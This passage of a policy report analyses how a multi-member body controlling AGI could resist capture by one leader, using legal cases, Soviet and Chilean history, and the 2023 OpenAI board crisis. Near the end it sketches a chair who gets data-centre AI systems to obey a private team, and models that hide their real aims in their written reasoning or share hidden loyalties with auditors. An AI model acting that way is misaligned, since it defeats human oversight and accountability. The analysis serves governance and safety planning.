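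The board's staff may be no safer than its members. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor quoted in the ABA Journal, finds the language of the FTC ruling exceptionally broad and thinks it could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The Court left open the position of lower-ranking officials, who could include an inspector who keeps an AGI project's usage logs.

Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), and the Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. Suppose a five-seat board needs four votes to approve a training run, however many seats are empty. A president who fires two opponents leaves three members and cannot get approval until the Senate confirms at least one more. Firing members would then stop the project rather than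 give the president control of it, provided that the law also barred temporary members and let fewer than four people order a shutdown.

A president might argue that such a rule is another way of making executive power depend on other people's consent. The Court has never questioned general rules on how agencies carry out their work, but Roberts quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning against an executive who needs the cooperation of counsellors. A board's legal position would be weaker the closer it came to binding the president personally.

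Congress could also limit the damage if a court struck down the members' protection from removal. The Court usually strikes out only the invalid protection, which leaves the agency's powers intact and under the president's control. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, pointed out that Congress may then need two-thirds of both chambers to take those powers back, because the president can veto an ordinary repeal. An AGI statute could provide that the board's power to approve training ends if its members lose their protection. The statute would also need to ban unapproved training, or the president could go ahead without the board.

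An older approach is to give some seats to people who already hold other offices. The Chief Justice sat on two early federal boards, one for the mint and one for the national debt. Roberts thinks the president could have removed the Chief Justice from those boards but accepts that the president could not have appointed a new Chief Justice to fill the seat. On a board that always needs the same number of keys, dismissing such a member would leave the president with one fewer key available to reach that number. It is very unclear whether today's courts would let a judge help run an AI programme.

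An AGI body that copied the Federal Reserve's legal form would probably not gain the Fed's legal protection. The Court based its exception on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses kept free of presidential control so that nobody could manipulate the currency for political ends. No similar precedent existed for AI or weapons programmes. Sotomayor asks why the exception should stop at monetary policy and how closely a new agency must resemble the old banks. Until the Court answers, founders would take a large risk by relying on the comparison.

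A treaty body would be better protected against a single American president, who could recall only the American representative, but less secure against a coalition of governments. In 2002 the United States sought to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, early in his second term. It threatened to withhold funding and obtained a special conference of member states, which dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful in 2003 and awarded Bustani damages, but by then he had been replaced. A treaty for an AGI body would need a tribunal that could keep a member in office while it heard the case, as American courts did for Lisa Cook, the Federal Reserve governor.

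Private trustees fall outside the *Slaughter* ruling because they do not exercise the president's power. The stockholders' power to change the Trust is a greater threat to Anthropic's trustees. A president could still pressure the company through contracts and export rules.

### Three attempts to remove a leader

Even fully protected members may be unable to dismiss the person in charge. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues tried twice, with opposite results.

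In June 1957, seven of the eleven full members of the Presidium, the Soviet party's top committee, tried to remove the party's leader, Nikita Khrushchev. They called a meeting on a pretext, had the premier, Nikolai Bulganin, chair it, and argued for days. Khrushchev refused to accept defeat, on the grounds that only the larger Central Committee, which had elected him, could dismiss him. The defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, sent military aircraft to bring the Central Committee's members to Moscow. Many were regional officials whose careers Khrushchev had advanced. The committee backed him and expelled his main opponents, and within months Khrushchev had dismissed Zhukov too.

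The colleagues who moved against Khrushchev in October 1964 had prepared for months, quietly sounding out Central Committee members. They met while he was on holiday by the Black Sea, then called him back to Moscow. Vladimir Semichastny, the head of the KGB, had taken control of Khrushchev's guards and telephone lines. After two days of criticism in the Presidium, Khrushchev gave in. The Central Committee had already gathered, and it approved his removal the same day.

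On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and to remove Greg Brockman as the board's chair. The majority was valid, but the directors gave Altman no warning and told Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, only minutes before the announcement. In their statement, they accused Altman of not being consistently candid with the board but gave no examples.

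The directors chose Mira Murati as interim chief executive, but she soon supported Altman's return, so they replaced her within two days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept unless the directors resigned. Many stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. One of the four directors, Ilya Sutskever, signed the employees' letter. A law firm later reviewed the events and concluded that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

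| | Khrushchev, 1957 | Khrushchev, 1964 | Altman, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who called the meeting | Opponents, on a pretext | Opponents, during his holiday | Four directors, without the chair |
| Who controlled communications | His allies could still summon supporters | The KGB, for his opponents | Neither side |
| Who could compel obedience | The army and KGB, which backed him | The KGB, which backed his opponents | Staff and Microsoft, which backed him |
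| Who heard his appeal | A committee full of people he had promoted | The same committee, won over in advance | Staff and investors, who had no vote |
| Outcome | He stayed and his opponents fell | He retired | He returned within five days |

In both 1957 and 1964, Khrushchev's opponents had a majority on the body that met first, so a majority there cannot explain why only the second attempt succeeded. Better preparation explains much of the difference. But Khrushchev was also weaker in 1964, after a failed farm policy and the Cuban missile crisis, and his opponents were nearly unanimous. The plotters of 1957 might therefore have failed even with a better procedure.

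The OpenAI case may be a poor guide to a body that has AGI. Altman's supporters had leverage because they could threaten to leave, and the company could not work without them. If AI did most of the work, a walkout would matter much less. A dismissal would then be more effective than OpenAI's if the AI obeyed whoever lawfully held the office, but it would have no effect if the AI was loyal to the dismissed leader.

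### A procedure for dismissing the head

Suppose the head of an AGI body holds one of its nine keys and cannot vote on their own dismissal. The other eight members must decide how many votes to require. If the head is abusing power, each of the eight might have a 70 percent chance of voting for dismissal, since some may be too loyal or too frightened to do so. If the head is honest and a rival wants the job, that chance might be 30 percent. If members decide independently, the results are as follows.

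| Votes needed from the other eight | Chance of removing an abusive head | Chance of removing an honest head |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 6% |
| 6 | 55% | 1% |
| 7 | 26% | 0.1% |

Requiring five votes to remove the head looks best if leaving an abuser in charge of AGI is much worse than losing a good leader. The body should count the votes out of eight and set no separate quorum, so that the head's allies cannot block the meeting by staying away.

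Members must also be able to meet. Xi Jinping approves the agendas of his own military commission, so his colleagues there can hardly put his removal on one. Britain's Conservative Party had a better rule, which let its members of parliament force a vote on their leader if 15 percent of them wrote to the chair of a backbench committee, who kept their names secret. They forced votes against the leader's wishes in 2003, 2018 and 2022, and the first removed Iain Duncan Smith. This is good evidence that a minority can get a vote when somebody independent of the leader receives the requests, though these leaders had no troops or secret police to stop the votes.

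It is harder to decide how much notice to give a head who faces removal. OpenAI's directors kept their plan secret and then could not explain it to their own staff, while the plotters of 1957 gave Khrushchev days to find help. An AGI body could give the head written reasons and 48 hours to reply, and suspend the head's access to the body's systems as soon as the notice arrives. The head could still consult a lawyer and see the evidence, but could not copy the weights or ask a model for compromising material on the members.

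The nearest precedent for suspending a leader's access is Semichastny's control of Khrushchev's telephones, which was part of a plot rather than a lawful procedure. Nobody has tried a lawful suspension against the head of an AI project. Staff outside the head's command would need to be able to cut off the head's access, and they might need to cut off the deputies' access too. Members could rehearse the suspension every year to find forgotten passwords. The head's access should return automatically after five days unless the members have voted to dismiss the head. Otherwise, a minority could keep an honest leader locked out.

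This reverses the rule that helped Cook. A member whom the leader wants to dismiss should stay in office during the dispute, while a leader whom the members have dismissed should stay out. Both rules are meant to keep the person who could do the most harm from exploiting the delay. An appeal could go to a court or tribunal that the leader did not appoint, with a deadline for its decision.

A secret ballot makes it harder for a leader to punish opponents. In November 2016, South Africa's parliament voted openly on a motion of no confidence in President Jacob Zuma, and no member of the governing party supported it. In August 2017 it voted on another by secret ballot, and at least 26 members of that party voted against him. Zuma survived both votes. He had also become less popular between them, so secrecy explains only part of the change.

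A secret ballot protects members who vote against the leader, but it also hides corrupt votes. In April 1972 West Germany's opposition leader, Rainer Barzel, fell two votes short of replacing Chancellor Willy Brandt in a secret ballot. East Germany's secret police had paid at least one opposition member to help keep Brandt in office. In a body of nine, members might also work out who had voted which way, especially if the head's AI systems had studied them for years.

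The body also needs somebody ready to take over as soon as the leader is removed. OpenAI's directors had an interim chief executive, but she did not share their view of the dismissal. An AGI body could choose its interim head every year, before any dispute arises, and from a different constituency than the leader's. Barring the interim head from the permanent job would remove one motive for plotting against the leader.

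### The constructive vote of no confidence

Under Germany's 1949 constitution, parliament can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor with a majority of all its members, and it must wait at least 48 hours between the motion and the vote. Political scientists call this a constructive vote of no confidence. The drafters remembered the Weimar Republic, where Nazis and Communists could vote together to bring down a government but would never have agreed on a new one.

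Barzel's attempt in 1972 was the first use of the rule. The second, in October 1982, replaced Helmut Schmidt with Helmut Kohl. Spain has a similar rule, which Pedro Sánchez used to replace Mariano Rajoy in 2018. All three attempts took place in parliaments with established parties, where the opposition had an obvious candidate.

A rule that members can remove the head of an AGI body only by electing a successor could protect an abusive head. Suppose six of the eight members want the head to go, but three support one successor and three support another. If a successor needs five votes, the head stays. Choosing an interim head in advance removes much of the need for the rule, because someone would always be in charge. Members could dismiss the head by a plain vote and then take a few weeks to elect a successor.

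A constructive vote makes more sense for disagreements over policy, where speed matters less. But a faction could call any disagreement misconduct to use the easier procedure. For a body that controls AGI, a plain vote is probably safer, with other limits on its misuse.

| Part of the procedure | Possible rule for a body of nine | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting without the head | Any three members can call one through an independent secretary | *Supported under conditions* |
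| Notice | Written reasons and 48 hours to reply | *Contested* |
| Suspended access | Starts with the notice and ends after five days without a dismissal | *Untested* |
| Secret ballot | Five of the other eight votes dismiss the head | *Contested* |
| Interim head | Members choose one each year, who cannot take the permanent job | *Contested* |
| Constructive vote | No dismissal until five members agree on a successor | *Contested* |

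### When removal becomes a purge

Peru shows that when removal is too easy to justify, legislators can turn it into an ordinary political tactic, even if it requires a two-thirds vote. Its constitution lets Congress remove a president for "permanent moral incapacity", a phrase with no settled meaning. Congress used the clause against Martín Vizcarra in 2020, Pedro Castillo in 2022 and Dina Boluarte in 2025. Castillo's removal was easy to defend because he had just tried to dissolve Congress illegally.

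An AGI body can reduce the danger of one person gaining control by making its head easier to dismiss than its other members. A dismissed head could go back to being one of nine keyholders, unless a tribunal found serious misconduct. Members should lose their seats only for stated causes, after a hearing, and with the agreement of both the tribunal and the constituency that appointed them. Otherwise, five allied members could dismiss their opponents one at a time until a replacement sided with them.

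Members who vote against a leader need protection if they lose. Khrushchev's main opponents lost their posts after failing to remove him in 1957, and three of the four directors who dismissed Altman left OpenAI's board when he returned. Members who expect to lose their seats will wait until they are certain of winning, which may be too late. The founding treaty could forbid any proceedings against a member for a year after a removal vote, except for crimes unrelated to the vote.

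Repeated votes are another danger. If an honest head faces a 6 percent risk of wrongful dismissal in each vote, and a faction can force a vote every month, the risk over a year is about 50 percent. The Conservative Party dealt with this by barring a second vote for twelve months. But a leader's allies could then arrange an early vote before the evidence was complete and protect the leader for a year. An AGI body could let its inspector lift the ban by reporting new evidence, since the inspector would have no vote and could not become head.

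## How the features work together, and what they cost

Most of the six features depend on some other rule to work. For example, an inspector who can reopen a removal vote is useful only while the chair cannot dismiss the inspector.

| Feature | What it depends on | What a leader can do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered terms | Protection against dismissal | Fire opponents and fill their seats early, as US presidents can at most agencies since *Slaughter* |
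| Independent constituencies | A fixed number of seats and a fixed list of appointers | Add seats and choose who fills them |
| Rotation | Limits on the posts a former chair may take | Leave the chair on time and take over the data centres |
| Incompatibility rule | Outside control over who holds the other post | Put a dependent ally in it |
| Sunset clauses | A renewal vote by members the leader did not choose | Renew the powers indefinitely |
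| Protected removal procedures | A court or tribunal outside the leader's control | Dismiss members first and argue about it later |

All six features also depend on the rule for amending the founding treaty, because a leader who can rewrite the treaty can delete any of them. The protection a feature gives is limited by the easiest way to break it, change it or get around it. Suppose a body needs eight keys to dismiss a member and seven to amend the treaty, but only five to add seats. A leader who wants control will add seats, so the high thresholds for the other two acts give little protection.

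### Hungary's two-thirds majority

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small ally won 53 percent of the party-list vote and 263 of the 386 seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament. A two-thirds majority could amend the constitution without a referendum, and the two parties had five seats more than they needed.

Since 1995, one clause had required four-fifths of members to approve the procedure for drafting a new constitution. But that requirement did not apply to amending the clause itself, so two-thirds could change it like any other. The new majority deleted it in July 2010.

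*Disabling the Constitution* (2012), by Miklós Bánkuti, Gábor Halmai and Kim Lane Scheppele, counts twelve constitutional amendments in the Fidesz government's first year, changing more than fifty provisions. An early one let Fidesz nominate Constitutional Court judges without other parties' agreement. After the court struck down a retroactive tax in October 2010, parliament removed most of its power to review tax and budget laws. Fidesz then enlarged the court and filled the new seats alone. In April 2011 parliament adopted a new constitution by 262 votes to 44.

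The court still resisted at times. In 2013 parliament responded to several of its rulings by writing the rejected provisions into the constitution, and barred the court from judging the content of amendments. Each of these steps followed the rules in force at the time.

The new constitution also put many subjects, including elections and the courts, under laws that only two-thirds of parliament could change. A later government with an ordinary majority therefore could not have reversed Fidesz's choices on those subjects. A strict amendment rule protects whatever is in the text, so it does harm if a leader captures the body and then tightens the rule.

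The simplest lesson for an AGI body is that its amendment rule must also apply to changes to the rule itself, and must count adding seats as an amendment. Hungary also shows the danger of letting one chamber decide everything in one vote. A treaty could require eight of nine keys, ratification by seven of the nine appointing governments, and a year's wait before the change takes effect. Members then could not extend their own terms without outside consent, and a new chair would be in office before any change applied.

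Requiring unanimity would be safer still, but it would block many good amendments. If each of nine members independently has an 80 percent chance of supporting a sound change, the change passes 91 percent of the time when six votes are required, 44 percent when eight are required and 13 percent when all nine are required.

### Chile's junta

The best-documented case of a multi-key body resisting its strongest member is Chile's military junta, which ran a brutal dictatorship. The heads of the army, navy, air force and national police formed the junta after overthrowing the elected government on September 11, 1973. Barros argues in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* that they shared the leadership to the end, though most scholars came to see the regime as the personal rule of the army's commander, Augusto Pinochet.

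Robert Barros began with the usual view but changed his mind in the early 1990s as he worked through the junta's papers, including word-for-word minutes of its meetings. A retired officer lent him the minutes.

From November 1973 every decree-law needed the signatures of all four commanders, and a statute of June 1974 required the junta to decide unanimously, which gave it a 4-of-4 threshold in this report's terms. The same statute gave executive power to Pinochet, who took the title of president that December. The commanders had first talked of taking turns as president, but that idea disappeared in the process, a change Barros calls "the demise of rotation." Pinochet could now run the government from day to day, but Barros finds that he could not make law without the other three.

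Gustavo Leigh, the air force commander, was the most troublesome of them. He opposed Pinochet's attempts to gather more power and spoke openly about a return to civilian rule. Formally, members could leave only through death, resignation or permanent disability, according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Chile* (1985). But in July 1978 the other three declared Leigh unfit to continue and replaced him with another air force general, Fernando Matthei. The commission's report records this as a resignation, while Weeks (2000), in *Waiting for Cincinnatus*, calls it "a virtual internal coup".

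Three members had removed the fourth, Leigh, from a body that was supposed to act unanimously. The protection failed because nobody outside the junta could check whether Leigh was unfit. But the air force kept its seat, and the junta kept its unanimity rule. Pinochet also wanted to combine executive and legislative power, but according to Barros the navy and air force commanders stopped him. The 1980 constitution was the compromise that ended this conflict.

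Under that constitution, which took effect in March 1981, Pinochet gave up his place on the junta to another army general. Amending it required a unanimous junta and a plebiscite. A constitutional court reviewed the laws that filled in its details, and in 1985 the court ruled that an independent electoral court had to oversee the vote on the next president.

That vote came on October 5, 1988. The commanders had nominated Pinochet for another eight years, and he lost by 54.7 percent to 43. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite* describes what followed. The government cut the junta's members off from the official count, so they relied on the opposition's count. To limit Pinochet's options, Matthei told reporters on his way into the presidential palace that the opposition seemed to have won. At about one in the morning, Pinochet asked the members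 to sign a document granting him extraordinary powers and spoke of having the armed forces seize the capital. Matthei refused twice. So did the police commander and Humberto Gordon, who held the army's seat and whom Pinochet could replace at any time.

Nobody had fully evaluated the intelligence in the American report. There were also obstacles besides the junta's refusal. Kornbluh (2013), in *Oscars*, a collection of declassified documents, describes a plan to announce false early results, provoke street clashes and use the clashes as a reason to suspend the vote. The plan failed when the police refused an order to lift their cordon against demonstrations. The United States had also warned the army, the junta and Pinochet against cancelling the plebiscite.

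| Rule | In Chile | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered terms | None; members had no fixed terms | The navy's commander served more than 16 years |
| Independent constituencies | Each service supplied a member | Held for the navy, air force and police, but Pinochet controlled the army's seat |
| Rotation | An informal plan for the presidency | Abandoned in 1974 |
| Incompatibility rule | The president left the junta in 1981 | Held, but Pinochet still commanded the army |
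| Sunset clauses | Six-month emergency powers; a presidential term that voters had to renew | Pinochet could renew the powers alone; the voters ended the term |
| Protected removal | Removal only for death, resignation or disability | Failed to protect Leigh |
| Amendment rule | Unanimity, and a plebiscite from 1981 | Held |

Historians who dispute this account point to what Pinochet controlled outside the junta's meetings. Genaro Arriagada showed how Pinochet used army promotions and retirements to end the careers of possible rivals. Karen Remmer, whose work Weeks summarises, argued that he used the secret police and personal loyalty to take power from the military as an institution, and that he purged opponents even in other services. Weeks thought Leigh's removal consolidated Pinochet's dominance. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights noted in 1985 that requiring unanimity also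 helped Pinochet, because his representative could block any law or amendment.

Huneeus takes a position between them in *Las consecuencias del caso Pinochet en la política chilena*. He calls Pinochet a "strong" dictator whose leadership was highly personal, but accepts that Pinochet gave up the presidency under the rules of 1980.

The two accounts partly describe different things. Minutes are good evidence of who could make laws but poor evidence of fear, since nobody would have recorded a threat from the secret police. Pinochet probably dominated the government and the army. But the question that matters most here is whether he could change the rules alone, and Barros has the better evidence on that, because Pinochet tried more than once and failed.

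The rules held partly because the members commanded services that had been separate organisations long before Chile's coup and had their own ships, aircraft and armed police. Barros concludes that a dictatorship can be limited only if it contains several independent powers. Pinochet was also weaker when his colleagues refused him in 1988, because he had just lost a national vote.

The veto protected the junta's members only from one another. When the four agreed, no court stopped them, and the regime killed or abducted about 3,000 people. An AGI body with the same structure could prevent one member from ruling alone and still let its members together abuse everyone outside it. Even the limit on Pinochet covered only one post. He remained head of the army until 1998, and in December 1990 he ordered its troops to barracks while the elected government was pressing him to resign.

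Strict amendment rules are graded *supported under conditions*. The conditions are that the rule also applies to changes to the rule itself, that no bloc can reach the threshold alone, and that the members who refuse have power of their own. The evidence comes from a few cases, but Pinochet's failed attempts are the kind that counts most.

### A power-seeking chair on a nine-seat body

A hypothetical AGI body has all six features. Nine governments each choose one member for a single nine-year term, and one term ends each year. The chair rotates annually and may not hold a security post. A major act needs six keys. Five of the other eight members can dismiss the chair, and an amendment needs eight keys and the approval of seven governments. The chair has two loyal colleagues and so starts with three keys.

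The chair first tries to pack the body with loyalists. Only one term ends during the chair's year, and another government fills that seat. Suppose the chair helps a friendly politician win power there and gains a fourth key. The chair's side is still two keys short of control, but it can now block any major act. Dismissing the chair also becomes harder, because only five of the other eight members are not loyalists and all five would have to vote for it, so the vote would fail if one of them was frightened or absent.

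Next the chair proposes changing the rules to add three seats for countries that have so far had no say. The cause is respectable, and some honest members support it. The proposal fails if two members refuse or three governments decline to ratify it. If a simple majority could add seats, the proposal would pass even without the packing. The chair's original three keys and two honest votes would make five, enough to pass it, and three new members who depended on the chair would then bring the chair's total to six.

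In a less obvious and more dangerous version, the chair asks the body's lawyer to advise that "major act" does not include running an existing model for internal purposes. If a simple majority of members can adopt that reading, the chair can change what the treaty means without amending it. Only a tribunal outside the body should be able to settle such questions.

The chair then declares an emergency and reports that a foreign AI has broken into the data centre. The chair may pause systems alone, but needs six keys to run a model with fewer logs. Suppose again that the chair has three keys and needs three more from the other six members. If each member has a 10 percent chance of agreeing, the chair succeeds less than 2 percent of the time. If a convincing false alarm raises that chance to 30 percent, the chair succeeds about a quarter of the time. The attempt usually fails at the vote, provided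 that members can check the story with the inspector. Chile's commanders similarly relied on the opposition's count when the government cut them off from the official one.

Finally, the chair stops putting proposals to the members, so they have nothing to vote on. Engineers friendly to the chair set up a small support team, and the AI systems that run the data centre begin to take instructions from it. This attempt can succeed without any change to the terms, seats or removal rules. Of the six features, only the incompatibility rule stands in its way, and that rule helps only if the people who guard the weights and keep the logs notice what is happening.

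Someone in a human organisation might refuse an order, as Forethought notes South Korean commanders did during the 2024 crisis. If a secret programme needs 20 officials, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing or reporting it, the programme has only a 12 percent chance of getting past all of them. If AI systems loyal to the chair do 18 of those jobs, that chance rises to 81 percent.

Its proposed remedies would restore some of that resistance. Governments would log all their AI use, and software would automatically flag suspicious behaviour to a court or a legislative committee. Developers would train government systems to follow the law as well as instructions. Forethought argues that AI could be easier to audit than officials because it reasons in writing and leaves records. That advantage disappears if a model's written reasoning conceals its real aims, or if the auditing model has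 the same hidden loyalty as the model it audits. The auditors would therefore need a model from a different source, and access that the chair's staff could not turn off.

None of these defences has been tested. A founder with limited time should probably spend more of it on them than on further refining the voting rules.

### What nine keys cost

The most obvious drawback is deadlock. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone who must agree before a change can be made. In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), he examined laws on working time and conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. He found that governments whose parties disagreed more passed fewer important laws. The same would probably hold for an AGI body that included rival governments.

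A body that delays loses ground if others keep building. At the pace METR measured, the length of the tasks a competitor's models can complete would grow by about a fifth each month the body could not decide. Forethought concedes that safeguards may slow a government's use of AI, and that protecting a democracy achieves little if that democracy then loses to a foreign competitor.

Committees need not be slower than individuals. In *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005), Alan Blinder and John Morgan had Princeton students set interest rates for a simulated economy, alone and in groups of five. The groups made better decisions and waited for no more data than individuals did before acting, even when they had to be unanimous. But the students shared a goal, and the experiment measured delay in rounds of data instead of minutes, so it is weak evidence of how rival governments would act in a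 crisis.

Past emergencies offer some reassurance that a body with many members can act quickly. On the evening of March 18, 2020, the 25 members of the European Central Bank's council agreed by telephone to a bond-buying programme of 750 billion euros. NATO's 19 governments invoked their mutual-defence clause the day after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In both cases a sudden shock hit everyone at once, and the members had an established way to meet. An ambiguous warning about an unsafe model might divide an AGI body's members for weeks, which makes it more important that one person can order a pause.

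Sharing a decision can also make each person less careful. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, participants heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Before the seizure ended, 85 percent of those who thought nobody else was listening reported it, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others could hear. Keyholders can likewise rely on one another to do the checking. If each of the other eight members has a 90 percent chance of approving a training run, one member's vote changes the result only about 3 percent of the time, so that member has little incentive to read a long safety report. The body could require each member to publish reasons for a vote on training or deployment, or at least give them to the government that appointed the member.

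Adding keyholders also adds people who can leak. If each keyholder has five aides, 54 people know the secret with nine keyholders, compared with six under a single commander. If each person has a 1 percent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 42 percent with nine keyholders and 6 percent with a single commander. Klaus Fuchs, who came to the Manhattan Project with its British team, gave the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb, but so did Theodore Hall, an American.

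Sharing the encryption key among members makes meetings harder to keep secret, but it makes the stored model safer. If a thief has a 5 percent chance of obtaining any one member's share, and the thefts are independent, the thief will get six of the nine shares about once in 870,000 attempts, compared with once in 20 for a key held by a lone commander. Some leaks from meetings are also welcome, since 54 witnesses are more likely than six to expose a chair who is planning a takeover.

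### Whether a slow body gets bypassed

A more serious objection is that these costs defeat the purpose. If the body is too slow, its members will bypass it, and they may then be accountable to no one. The United States bypassed its allies in this way in 2001. American officers had disliked letting other governments review bombing targets during the Kosovo war of 1999. When NATO offered to help after September 11, the United States ran the war in Afghanistan largely outside the alliance's command.

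Rigid amendment rules have the same effect. America's first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, required all 13 states to approve any change. Rhode Island alone blocked a tax on imports in 1782, and New York blocked another version a few years later. The delegates who met in 1787 to revise the Articles instead wrote a new constitution that needed only nine states' approval to take effect.

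One reply is that leaders often bypass colleagues who are not slow. Mahathir bypassed his finance minister, Anwar, because Anwar disagreed with the bailouts, and a faster cabinet would not have changed that. Lowering the threshold to please an impatient chair may therefore reduce protection without making the chair less likely to bypass colleagues.

Another safeguard is to remove good-faith reasons for bypassing the body. Members could agree in advance on a list of defensive acts, such as using a named model to repair a power grid, and let any three members start one of these acts for 48 hours. Changing the list should require the full amendment procedure, or the list will grow until it covers everything.

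The United States could ignore NATO's procedures because it had its own aircraft. To ignore an AGI body, a government would need a comparable system or physical control of the shared one, so the country hosting the data centres would be the most tempted. Splitting the computing power between two or three countries would make the body more expensive to run, but no single host could seize all of it.
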